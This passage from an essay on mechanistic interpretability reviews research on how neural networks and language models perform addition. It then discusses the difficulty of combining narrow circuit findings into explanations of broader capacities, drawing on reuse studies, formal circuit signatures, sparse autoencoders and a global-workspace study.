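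| Pair | Direction of midpoint from centre | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 51.4° | 1.00 |
| 0 + 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 4 + 5 | 231.4° | 0.90 |
| 3 + 6 | 231.4° | 0.22 |

The two directions are exactly opposite. Doubling either gives 102.9°, the angle for 2. The resulting scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where the extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The correct answer to 3 + 6 therefore gets a score of only 0.22 from this circle, compared with 1 for a Clock. It is still the highest score, but a little noise could put another answer ahead. Pizza networks reduce this problem by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.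 A Clock network with three circles got 100%.

The logits' dependence on a − b helps to show which method a network uses, as timing does for Cummins's multiplying machines. Researchers should still be cautious about a formula that fits the logits well, because it may describe the wrong method. In Zhong and colleagues' results for the Pizza network's isolated circles, the correct Pizza formula accounts for about 99% of the variance in the logits, but the incorrect Clock formula still accounts for about 75%.

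Which method a network uses depends partly on its architecture. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which simple neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different strengths of attention and found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger. In wider networks, the switch required stronger attention.

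Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on validation data had circular representations. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these methods for future study. The percentages depend on the settings they chose to sample, but they show that we can't infer that a network uses a circle just because it adds modulo 59.

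The circles do appear in very different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) concerns a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The model received numbers as pictures and produced a picture of the answer. It learned periodic features and combined them using the same trigonometric identities.

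Finding a circle also does not show that a network is adding. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes that multiplication modulo a prime has the same kind of structure as modular addition if zero is excluded. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which investigates whether networks learn similar methods for a wider class of operations, instead describes Fourier transforms, the mathematics behind these circles, as specific to modular addition. In multiplication modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 before returning to 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network with the six numbers in this order around a circle could multiply them by adding angles. Researchers would have to check the order of the numbers to tell which function the network computes.

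### Language models and collections of rules

Training a small network on one task strongly favours a neat method for it. Language models, however, learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and they have many more neurons than arithmetic needs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that these models learn a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make certain answers more likely.

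They studied four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with numbers from 0 to 300 and all four basic operations. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. For addition, a circuit with only six attention heads and all the MLPs had a faithfulness of 97%. This shows that the other heads matter little, but it is almost no help in explaining how the MLPs add, because the circuit includes them whole.

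Nikankin and colleagues looked at individual neurons and found that about 200 in each of the later layers were enough for high faithfulness. One neuron, for example, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a particular remainder, a pattern of digits, or two equal operands. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. A match required more than 60% overlap between the prompts that most activated the neuron and those the rule covers.

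An invented example shows how crude rules can pick out an exact answer. Suppose that three rules apply to 36 + 59:

| Candidate | Between 90 and 99 (+2) | Ends in 5 (+2) | Odd (+1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 94 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 95 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 97 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

No single rule gives 95, but it is the only candidate that satisfies all three.

To test whether the model depends on such rules, Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy started at 95% and fell by an average of 29% on prompts to which the rule applied. It fell by less on other prompts. They then ablated, for each prompt, only neurons for the rules that should apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer for the applicable rules reduced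 accuracy to almost zero at every stage of training they checked.

The account doesn't explain how the adding happens. For a neuron to respond to sums that end in 5, something must already have combined the last digits of the two numbers. Calling the neuron's behaviour a heuristic describes when it responds, but not how the network combines the digits. By Cummins's standard, the explanation improves only if this step turns out to be much simpler than addition.

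### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, investigated what these neurons read. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, a model from 2021, got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. They propose that the models represent a number a by its position on a line and on four circles:

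a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so a line combined with several circles is called a generalized helix. Each circle has a period T, the number of units in a full turn, so the circle with T = 10 represents a number's last digit and the circle with T = 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

On this account, the models add with a version of the Clock. For 36 + 59, the positions on the T = 10 circle are 0.6 and 0.9 of a turn, which add up to 1.5 turns, the position for 5. On the T = 100 circle, 0.36 and 0.59 add up to 0.95 of a turn, the position for 95. But 195 has the same position on that circle, so the model needs something more, such as the line, to tell the two apart.

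Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the vector at that number with the helix for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. They compared this with patching in the actual vector, and with the best nine-number summary of the vectors that makes no assumption about circles. They repeated the test on five other tasks:

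| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Nine-number summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the actual vector. For the last task, which only requires repeating *a*, it has 68% of the effect and does slightly worse than the generic summary. GPT-J evidently represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out. The helix is a good part of an explanation of how GPT-J adds, but a study of how GPT-J represents numbers would need more.

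Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J performs the addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for a and b to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into logits. Twenty of the 448 heads had 84% of the effect of all the heads together, and 11 of the 28 MLPs had 95% of the effect of all the MLPs. When they kept about 1% of the neurons and replaced their inputs with fitted formulas based on the helix, the model achieved roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

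The helix study does not establish how the MLPs get from the helices for a and b to the helix for a + b. It suggests that the MLPs may use trigonometric identities, but it could not isolate the calculation. So neither this study nor the one on heuristics has found the operation that does the adding.

### An approximate sum and a last digit

A third account comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study used attribution graphs, which map how features inside a model influence one another. To add 36 and 59, Haiku combined two paths, one that produced an approximate sum and one that worked out the last digit.

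Two such paths are enough to determine the answer. If the approximate path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the other path gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95. The approximate path can be off by several units without causing an error, but if it is off by much more, the answer becomes 85 or 105.

The three accounts are more compatible than their names suggest. On the helix's T = 100 circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a slightly noisy reading gives an approximate sum. On the T = 10 circle they are 36° apart, so the last digit is much harder to misread. Nikankin and colleagues could interpret a neuron that reads the T = 10 circle as a rule about answers that end in 5. They accept that models use such periodic features but regard them as part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together.

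Researchers still disagree about whether the network first builds a representation of the sum, which later neurons share, or whether many rules contribute separately. In GPT-J, patching in the helix for a + b restored much of the right answer, which favours a shared representation. The helix worked less well in Llama3.1-8B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark think probably uses modified algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues did their most detailed work on the closely related Llama3-8B. Each group reports broadly similar results for the other models it tested, but the best evidence for each account comes from a different model.

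| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model studied most closely | Llama3-8B | GPT-J |
| Numbers | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Prompts used for patching | Only those the model answers correctly | Only those the model answers correctly |
| Main further test | Ablating the neurons for a rule | Replacing vectors and neuron inputs with helix formulas |
| Share explained | 97% faithfulness for the addition circuit, with whole MLPs | 86% of the effect of the first number's vector; about 75% of performance with fitted neuron inputs |

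### Errors of exactly ten

GPT-J gets about one sum in five wrong. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model fails to carry. If it did, answers 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they found no significant difference. They treat this as a refutation, but it is only weaker evidence against the carrying explanation.

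Their alternative explanation is based on the mechanism. GPT-J represents the last digit well but sometimes gets the other digits wrong. Its logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so a number 10 away from the right answer also gets a high score. The logits also tend to favour smaller numbers, which would explain why the answer is more often too low than too high.

The two-path account also predicts errors of exactly 10, so the pattern fits both accounts. It does count against simple addition along a line, which should mostly produce errors of 1 or 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding along a line fitted to GPT-J's own number representations. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. The line fitted very well, but neighbouring numbers on it were too close together to distinguish reliably, given the remaining noise.

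### Whether this is the ability to add

For the networks trained on modular arithmetic, a complete explanation of the narrow behaviour is also a complete explanation of the general capacity. This is possible because Nanda and colleagues chose a function with only 12,769 possible inputs, all of which they could check, and because one mechanism produces the answers.

Ordinary addition has no largest input, and the studies of language models cover a small corner of it. Both used numbers that the model receives as a single token. Even within that range, GPT-J's representations change abruptly at 100, so the helix for two-digit numbers doesn't simply continue. Kantamneni and Tegmark add that Gemma-2-9B, which receives each digit as a separate token, must use additional algorithms to put the digits together. What they have partly explained is therefore how certain models compute

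f: {0, …, 99} × {0, …, 99} → {0, …, 198}, where f(a, b) = a + b.

One could reply that a limited, imperfect ability to add is still an ability to add. People make mistakes with long sums in their heads, and a pocket calculator fails when the answer doesn't fit on its display, but we still say that both can add. This is right as a point about what to call the ability. A model that gets 98% of two-digit sums right can add two-digit numbers, whatever method it uses.

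But the reply doesn't make the explanation broader. The calculator's limit comes from its size, because its method repeats the same step for each column of digits and would work for 30 columns as well as three. Someone who understands that step can predict what a larger calculator would do. A neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with answers between 1,150 and 1,180, which would need other neurons. The T = 10 circle is an intermediate case. It could supply the last digit of any sum if the network also placed larger numbers on it, but something else would have to supply the other digits. How far an explanation of bounded addition extends therefore depends on the mechanism, and researchers can't infer it from the definition of addition.

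Both studies used only correctly answered prompts in their patching experiments, which reduces noise but narrows the immediate question to how the model gets sums right when it does. An explanation of the model's actual, imperfect ability should also cover its failures. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable rules on average, but those rules gave the right answer slightly less total support. That difference is too small to predict with much confidence which sums the model will miss. GPT-J gets roughly 1,950 of the 10,000 two-digit sums wrong, and a demanding test of any account would be to predict which ones from the mechanism alone.

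## Combining narrow findings into an explanation of a capacity

To predict which sums GPT-J gets wrong, researchers would need to know how its separate ways of finding the last digit and the rough size of an answer work together. Other capacities pose the same problem on a larger scale. Explaining how a network keeps track of who did what, for example, would probably require combining several narrow mechanisms. Together, those mechanisms must cover the full range of inputs to which the capacity applies. Researchers also need to know how the mechanisms interact and what selects one over another, and the combined explanation must hold for cases they did not use to build it.

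### Why good parts may not add up

Suppose a network answers questions about stories in five steps. It finds the names, links pronouns to them, works out who acted, works out who was affected, and produces the answer. For each step, researchers have an explanation that correctly predicts what the network does on 90% of stories. If the explanations fail independently, all five are right on

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59%

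of stories. For the whole account to be right on 90%, each explanation would have to be right on about 97.9%.

The failures may not be independent, and this makes a large difference:

| Where the five explanations fail | All five are right |
|---|---|
| All on the same stories | 90% |
| Independently | 59% |
| Never two on the same story | 50% |

Five separate studies that each report 90% can't show which row applies. Researchers have to test all five explanations on the same stories to find out. Running the explanations in sequence, with each starting from the previous one's prediction, would be better still.

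Coverage is easiest to check if researchers divide the inputs beforehand, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did when they grouped tokens by how common they are. In their largest model, all 25 heads with the standard induction pattern belonged to the core that the groups shared. This fits their other evidence that the model uses one copying mechanism for all the groups, but it doesn't show whether the model copies computer code the same way as prose.

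Some researchers hope that a network's abilities divide naturally into separate skills. In their quantization model of neural scaling, Michaud and colleagues propose that average performance improves smoothly because the network learns many such skills, each abruptly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms that Pythia models abruptly learn one of these skills, continuing a numbered list, and attributes the jump to their learning particular attention patterns. If all abilities were like this, researchers could list a network's skills, but they could not tell from the list what happens when two skills would lead to different answers.

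Measuring each mechanism separately doesn't settle that either. Suppose a mechanism for avoiding repeated names favours "John" by 2.0 in some story, and a mechanism for following events favours "Mary" by 3.0. Adding these effects together predicts that the network will favour "Mary" by 1.0. But if the first mechanism also halves the effect of the second when both are active, the network will favour "John" by 0.5. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026), which measures how well one attention head can substitute for another, reports a gap between its results for pairs of heads and its results from intervening on several heads together, and recommends modelling the interactions among larger groups.

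Transfer also needs to be tested separately. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) distinguishes between an intervention working, working again on fresh data, and still working when the format changes. The first two don't establish the third. The paper cites evidence that function vectors can change a model's behaviour in one format without having the same effect in another.

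Transfer to other networks is even harder. According to *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), models of about 1 billion parameters with different architectures use different heads, and even different types of attention pattern, to identify the indirect object. Some networks may not have the behaviour at all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* finds that, at the size of GPT-2 small, training runs that differ only in their random starting point often fail to learn it.

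### Parts that serve more than one task

Combining findings would be much easier if networks used the same parts for many tasks. In the worst case, a model handles every task differently, and a separate circuit for each would be no easier to understand than the whole model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether parts are reused by comparing the Mary-and-John task with one about colours. A prompt in the colour task might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask what colour the pencil is. Each prompt also includes one worked example.

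They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small did badly on the colour task. They first found that the larger model completes the Mary-and-John sentences with much the same circuit as the smaller one. In the colour task, some heads detect that "pencil" in the question appeared earlier. Three "content gatherer" heads then bring information about the pencil to the final position, where mover heads use it to copy a colour. Detecting the repeated word therefore helps the mover heads find the right colour, whereas in the Mary-and-John sentences it helps them avoid copying the repeated name.

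Of the 32 heads important in at least one task, 25 (78%) were important in both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head were important only in the names task, and the three content gatherers were important only in the colours task.

Some circuits overlap much less. Merullo and colleagues also traced a circuit for choosing a plausible end date for a war that began in, say, 1732. Of its 18 components, three were also in the name circuit and four in the colour circuit. In a circuit for naming capital cities, four of 16 components were in both. These figures aren't quite comparable with the 78%, which is a share of all the heads in either circuit. As a share of the 28 heads in the colour circuit alone, the overlap with the name circuit is 89%. But Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because it seemed to call for a similar strategy, so neither the 78% nor the 89% is an estimate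 of how much two typical tasks share.

Their most interesting experiment was an attempt to repair the model. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they gave the mover heads no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours:

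| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong answers was almost certain to help. The effect further along in the network is better evidence. Based on the name circuit, mover heads should attend less to whatever the inhibition heads mark. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted the inhibition heads, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The finding about names therefore correctly predicted how the same heads would interact in a different task.

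The two tasks shared fewer individual heads in larger models. They shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten heads that mattered most for the names task in GPT-2 XL still behaved as mover or negative mover heads on the colour task. A larger network has more heads that can do the same job, so counting shared heads may underestimate how much it shares between tasks.

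Components shared between tasks can also do a fairly uninteresting job. The four components that the capital-city circuit shared with the others were all mover heads, which copy out an answer that other parts of the network have worked out. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar ambiguity in its comparison of a symbolic task with an ordinary-language one. Both tasks require a yes or no, so the overlap could come from how the model weighs evidence or only from how it processes the answer. The paper concludes that nobody should assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

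### What lesions revealed about a microprocessor

A list of shared and unshared parts can mislead even if every entry is correct. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a simulated processor of the kind used in early home computers. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. In one experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

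Some transistors turned out to be necessary for only one of the games. Each does a small job, such as helping with one step of an arithmetic operation, and a game fails without it if the game's program needs that operation. A researcher who didn't know this might mistake one for a "Donkey Kong transistor". Testing more games would extend the list of which transistors each game needs, but it wouldn't explain how transistors form adders and registers, or how the processor carries out instructions.

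The experiment is a good test of the method because engineers already know how the processor works. It shows that accurate causal results about several behaviours don't necessarily lead to an explanation of the system that produces those behaviours. Researchers who ablate attention heads on three tasks and name the heads after the tasks they disrupt risk the same problem.

The processor study doesn't show that neural networks are like processors, or that researchers can't explain them. Training adjusts a network's weights to do particular things with text, so some of its parts may specialise by task, whereas nobody designed the processor's transistors for Donkey Kong. Circuit researchers also do more than disable one part at a time. Path patching can show what information one head passes to another, and ablating several heads together can reveal backup heads that a single ablation would miss.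 Merullo and colleagues' prediction about the mover heads is a finding about how the network's parts work together, which disabling single parts can't reveal.

### A common language for circuits

Researchers can combine findings only if they can tell whether two findings concern the same mechanism. In *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) argue that circuits often remain "isolated experimental artefacts" because the field has no shared formal way to represent what they compute. They propose describing each circuit in two ways. A *causal functional signature* records what its components do, based on their causal effects and the kinds of token involved. An *architectural signature* describes its structure in terms that don't depend on the size of the model. They learn the architectural signatures using inductive logic programming, a method for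 finding general logical rules that fit a set of examples.

To compare descriptions, they use a relation called θ-subsumption. *Generalization of Clauses under Implication* gives the standard definition. A description C θ-subsumes a description D if there is a substitution θ for C's variables such that

Cθ ⊆ D,

which means that, after the substitution, every statement in C is also in D. Here is an invented example, in which A and B are variables and the other letters with numbers are heads:

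| Description | Statements |
|---|---|
| General description | A comes before B; B copies a token |
| Circuit for names | h3 comes before h7; h7 copies a token; h7 attends to names |
| Circuit for colours | g2 comes before g9; g9 copies a token; g9 attends to colours |

Replacing A with h3 and B with h7 in the general description gives part of the description of the name circuit, and replacing them with g2 and g9 gives part of the description of the colour circuit. The two circuits therefore count as instances of one general type, although they share no heads and could come from different models.

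The statements are hard to choose. This general description also fits an induction circuit, whose later head copies a token. If researchers add a statement that repeated tokens determine what the later head avoids, the description will still fit the name circuit but will exclude both the induction circuit and Merullo and colleagues' colour circuit. The formalism makes the choice explicit, which is useful when people disagree, but it can't show which description identifies a mechanism that matters for the capacity.

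Aljaafari and colleagues report that their architectural signatures reveal different strategies for different types of task, such as copying through attention and linking pieces of information through MLPs. They also say they can transfer signatures across model sizes and architectures. The signatures separated circuits better than two standard ways of comparing graphs, which is evidence that they pick up real differences in structure. To show that two circuits with the same signature compute the same thing, one would also want to swap activity between them, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did between token groups.

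Other formal work illustrates how little a circuit may explain. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) represents the usual claim about a circuit as a model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that connects or disconnects the rest of the network. The claim is true if the output stays the same when the switch is off. The model therefore locates the computation without describing its steps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any network trivially satisfies the paper's formal definition of a circuit, because one can treat the whole network as a single component, which gives a description with no error but no explanatory value.

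### Decomposing a network without choosing a behaviour

Researchers can try to decompose the whole network first and then ask what its parts do, instead of combining circuits for separate tasks. Starting with the whole network comes closest to the whole-system explanation that Kästner and Crook want, and it avoids the risk of choosing an unrepresentative behaviour at the start.

Sparse autoencoders decompose a network's activity into features. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used them to extract millions of features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and reported that the features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activity, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. The method assumes that only a few features are active at a time, and researchers must still work out what each feature means and how the features affect one another.

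Attribution graphs address the last of these problems, but they include "error" terms for activity that the features don't capture. In Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found the two paths for addition, researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The successful cases are probably not a random sample of what the model does, which is a reason for caution about how much of its behaviour the graphs can explain. Each graph also explains only one output on one prompt, so researchers still have to find out what many graphs have in common.

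Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights instead of its activity. It writes the weights W as a sum,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ,

and searches for components such that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Weights are an attractive thing to decompose because they stay the same for every input, whereas activity depends on the inputs researchers happen to collect. When Braun and colleagues introduced a version of the method in 2025, they recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. This is encouraging, but a language model might need far more components, and people might not be able to make sense of them.

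A small error in the sum doesn't show that a decomposition is right. The single component P₁ = W has no error, just as a circuit that contains the whole network has none. The case for a decomposition therefore depends on the further requirement that few components matter for each input. It is an open question whether the components that best meet this requirement are also the best ones for explaining a capacity.

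### Three varieties of understanding

A theory of what researchers are looking for can also help to organise the findings. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the view, common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three varieties of understanding and associate each with a kind of internal organisation:

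| Variety | What the model connects | Internal organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions or appearances of one thing | A feature |
| State-of-the-world | Facts about things, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player | Links between features |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A compact circuit that replaces memorised answers |

Networks that switch from memorising sums to adding on a circle fit the last row. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of conceptual understanding is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is active when the bridge is mentioned in different languages or shown in images, and its strongest activations are specific to that bridge.

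The feature also affects what the model writes. When Anthropic set it to ten times its normal maximum and someone asked about Claude's physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take such results to show that the model actively uses the feature to generate its output. The experiment shows that the feature can control the output, but ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation. Swapping or removing the feature at ordinary strength would give better evidence of what it does in an ordinary conversation.

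Beckmann and Queloz think that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with memorised text and shallow rules of thumb, so they don't claim that a model understands everything it gets right. They think one should ask which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task. This is more useful than arguing about whether language models in general understand anything. When a model has both a rule and a set of memorised answers, the framework leaves it to further research to find out which the model will use for the next question. The evidence for different tiers also comes partly from different systems, since the best-understood compact circuits belong to small networks that researchers trained on a single task.

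### A shared workspace

Another theory-led study addresses how mechanisms interact. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes available for conscious report and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have something with a similar function. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

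They began with a single property of the workspace, which is that people can report what is in it. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the running sum at one position would change the final vector at that position and later ones, then averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final vector at position t′) / ∂(running sum at position t), for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying a running sum by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token. A high score means that activity of this kind generally makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. Each token has its own direction, and Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the part of the model's activity that can be built from a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25.

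They then tested whether the J-space has other properties the theory ascribes to a workspace. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scores highly in the middle layers. Swapping its direction for that of "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, swapping the unspoken intermediate step produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

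The most relevant test for combining mechanisms applied many operations to one representation. If the model's mechanisms for naming capitals, languages and continents all read from a shared format, replacing "France" with "China" should change all three answers correctly, and it did. Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The failures mostly involved words that had scored weakly to begin with, especially numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words don't match how it represents them.

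Other processes use the same information without reading it from the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Writes Spanish | Writes Spanish |
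| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

Someone who explained only how the model continues Spanish text would therefore miss the representation it uses to answer questions about the language, because the two behaviours use the same fact through different mechanisms.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split concept representations into a part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping in another concept's J-space part put that concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. So the share of variance that a decomposition captures can be a poor guide to how much of a capacity it explains. A set of features could account for 93% of the variance in these representations and still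 miss most of what determines the model's reports.

Drawing on a theory led the researchers to run tests they might not otherwise have thought of. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, note in their invited commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the study changed partly in response to their questions. But the theory also describes separate specialised processors and recurrent loops that sustain activity. Gurnee and colleagues say that transformers have no obvious equivalent of the processors, and no such loops while they compute a single token. The similarity in function is therefore a finding about these models, and doesn't justify assuming that the rest of the theory applies to them.

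The study explains more about how mechanisms share information than about what selects them. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, and they haven't found the mechanism that puts information into it. Their method also misses concepts that have no single-token name, and it doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. For the Mary-and-John sentence, a list containing "Mary", "John" and "drink" would leave out who gave the drink to whom, which an explanation of keeping track of events must include.

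### Capacities that take many tokens

Most circuit methods explain a single output token. The studies of names and sums measured the logits for the next token, and an attribution graph traces the causes of one output. Many capacities people care about, such as writing a proof or carrying out a long plan, appear only over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Repeating a one-token analysis at every position would produce many explanations, which researchers would still have to combine.

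A model may also prepare for a word well before writing it. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night". At the start of the second line, the word "fight" scored highly, and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The planned rhyme had affected the choice between "coming" and "morning", so an explanation of that choice based only on what sounds natural after "the" would be incomplete.

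Writing out intermediate steps can also change the mechanism a model uses. Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions while Sonnet 4.5 solved mathematical word problems. This harmed performance much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They suggest that the written steps replace some of the computation the model would otherwise do internally. A circuit for answering immediately may therefore be a poor explanation of how the same model solves the same problem when it writes out its steps.

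To explain the longer process, researchers have to intervene on the text as well as the network. Suppose a model works out 23 × 14 by writing 92, then 230, then 322. If researchers change the 92 to 93 and the model then answers 323, this would show that it adds the numbers in the text. If it still answers 322, it has either recomputed the first step or found the answer some other way, and an explanation of how it adds 92 and 230 would not explain how it multiplies.
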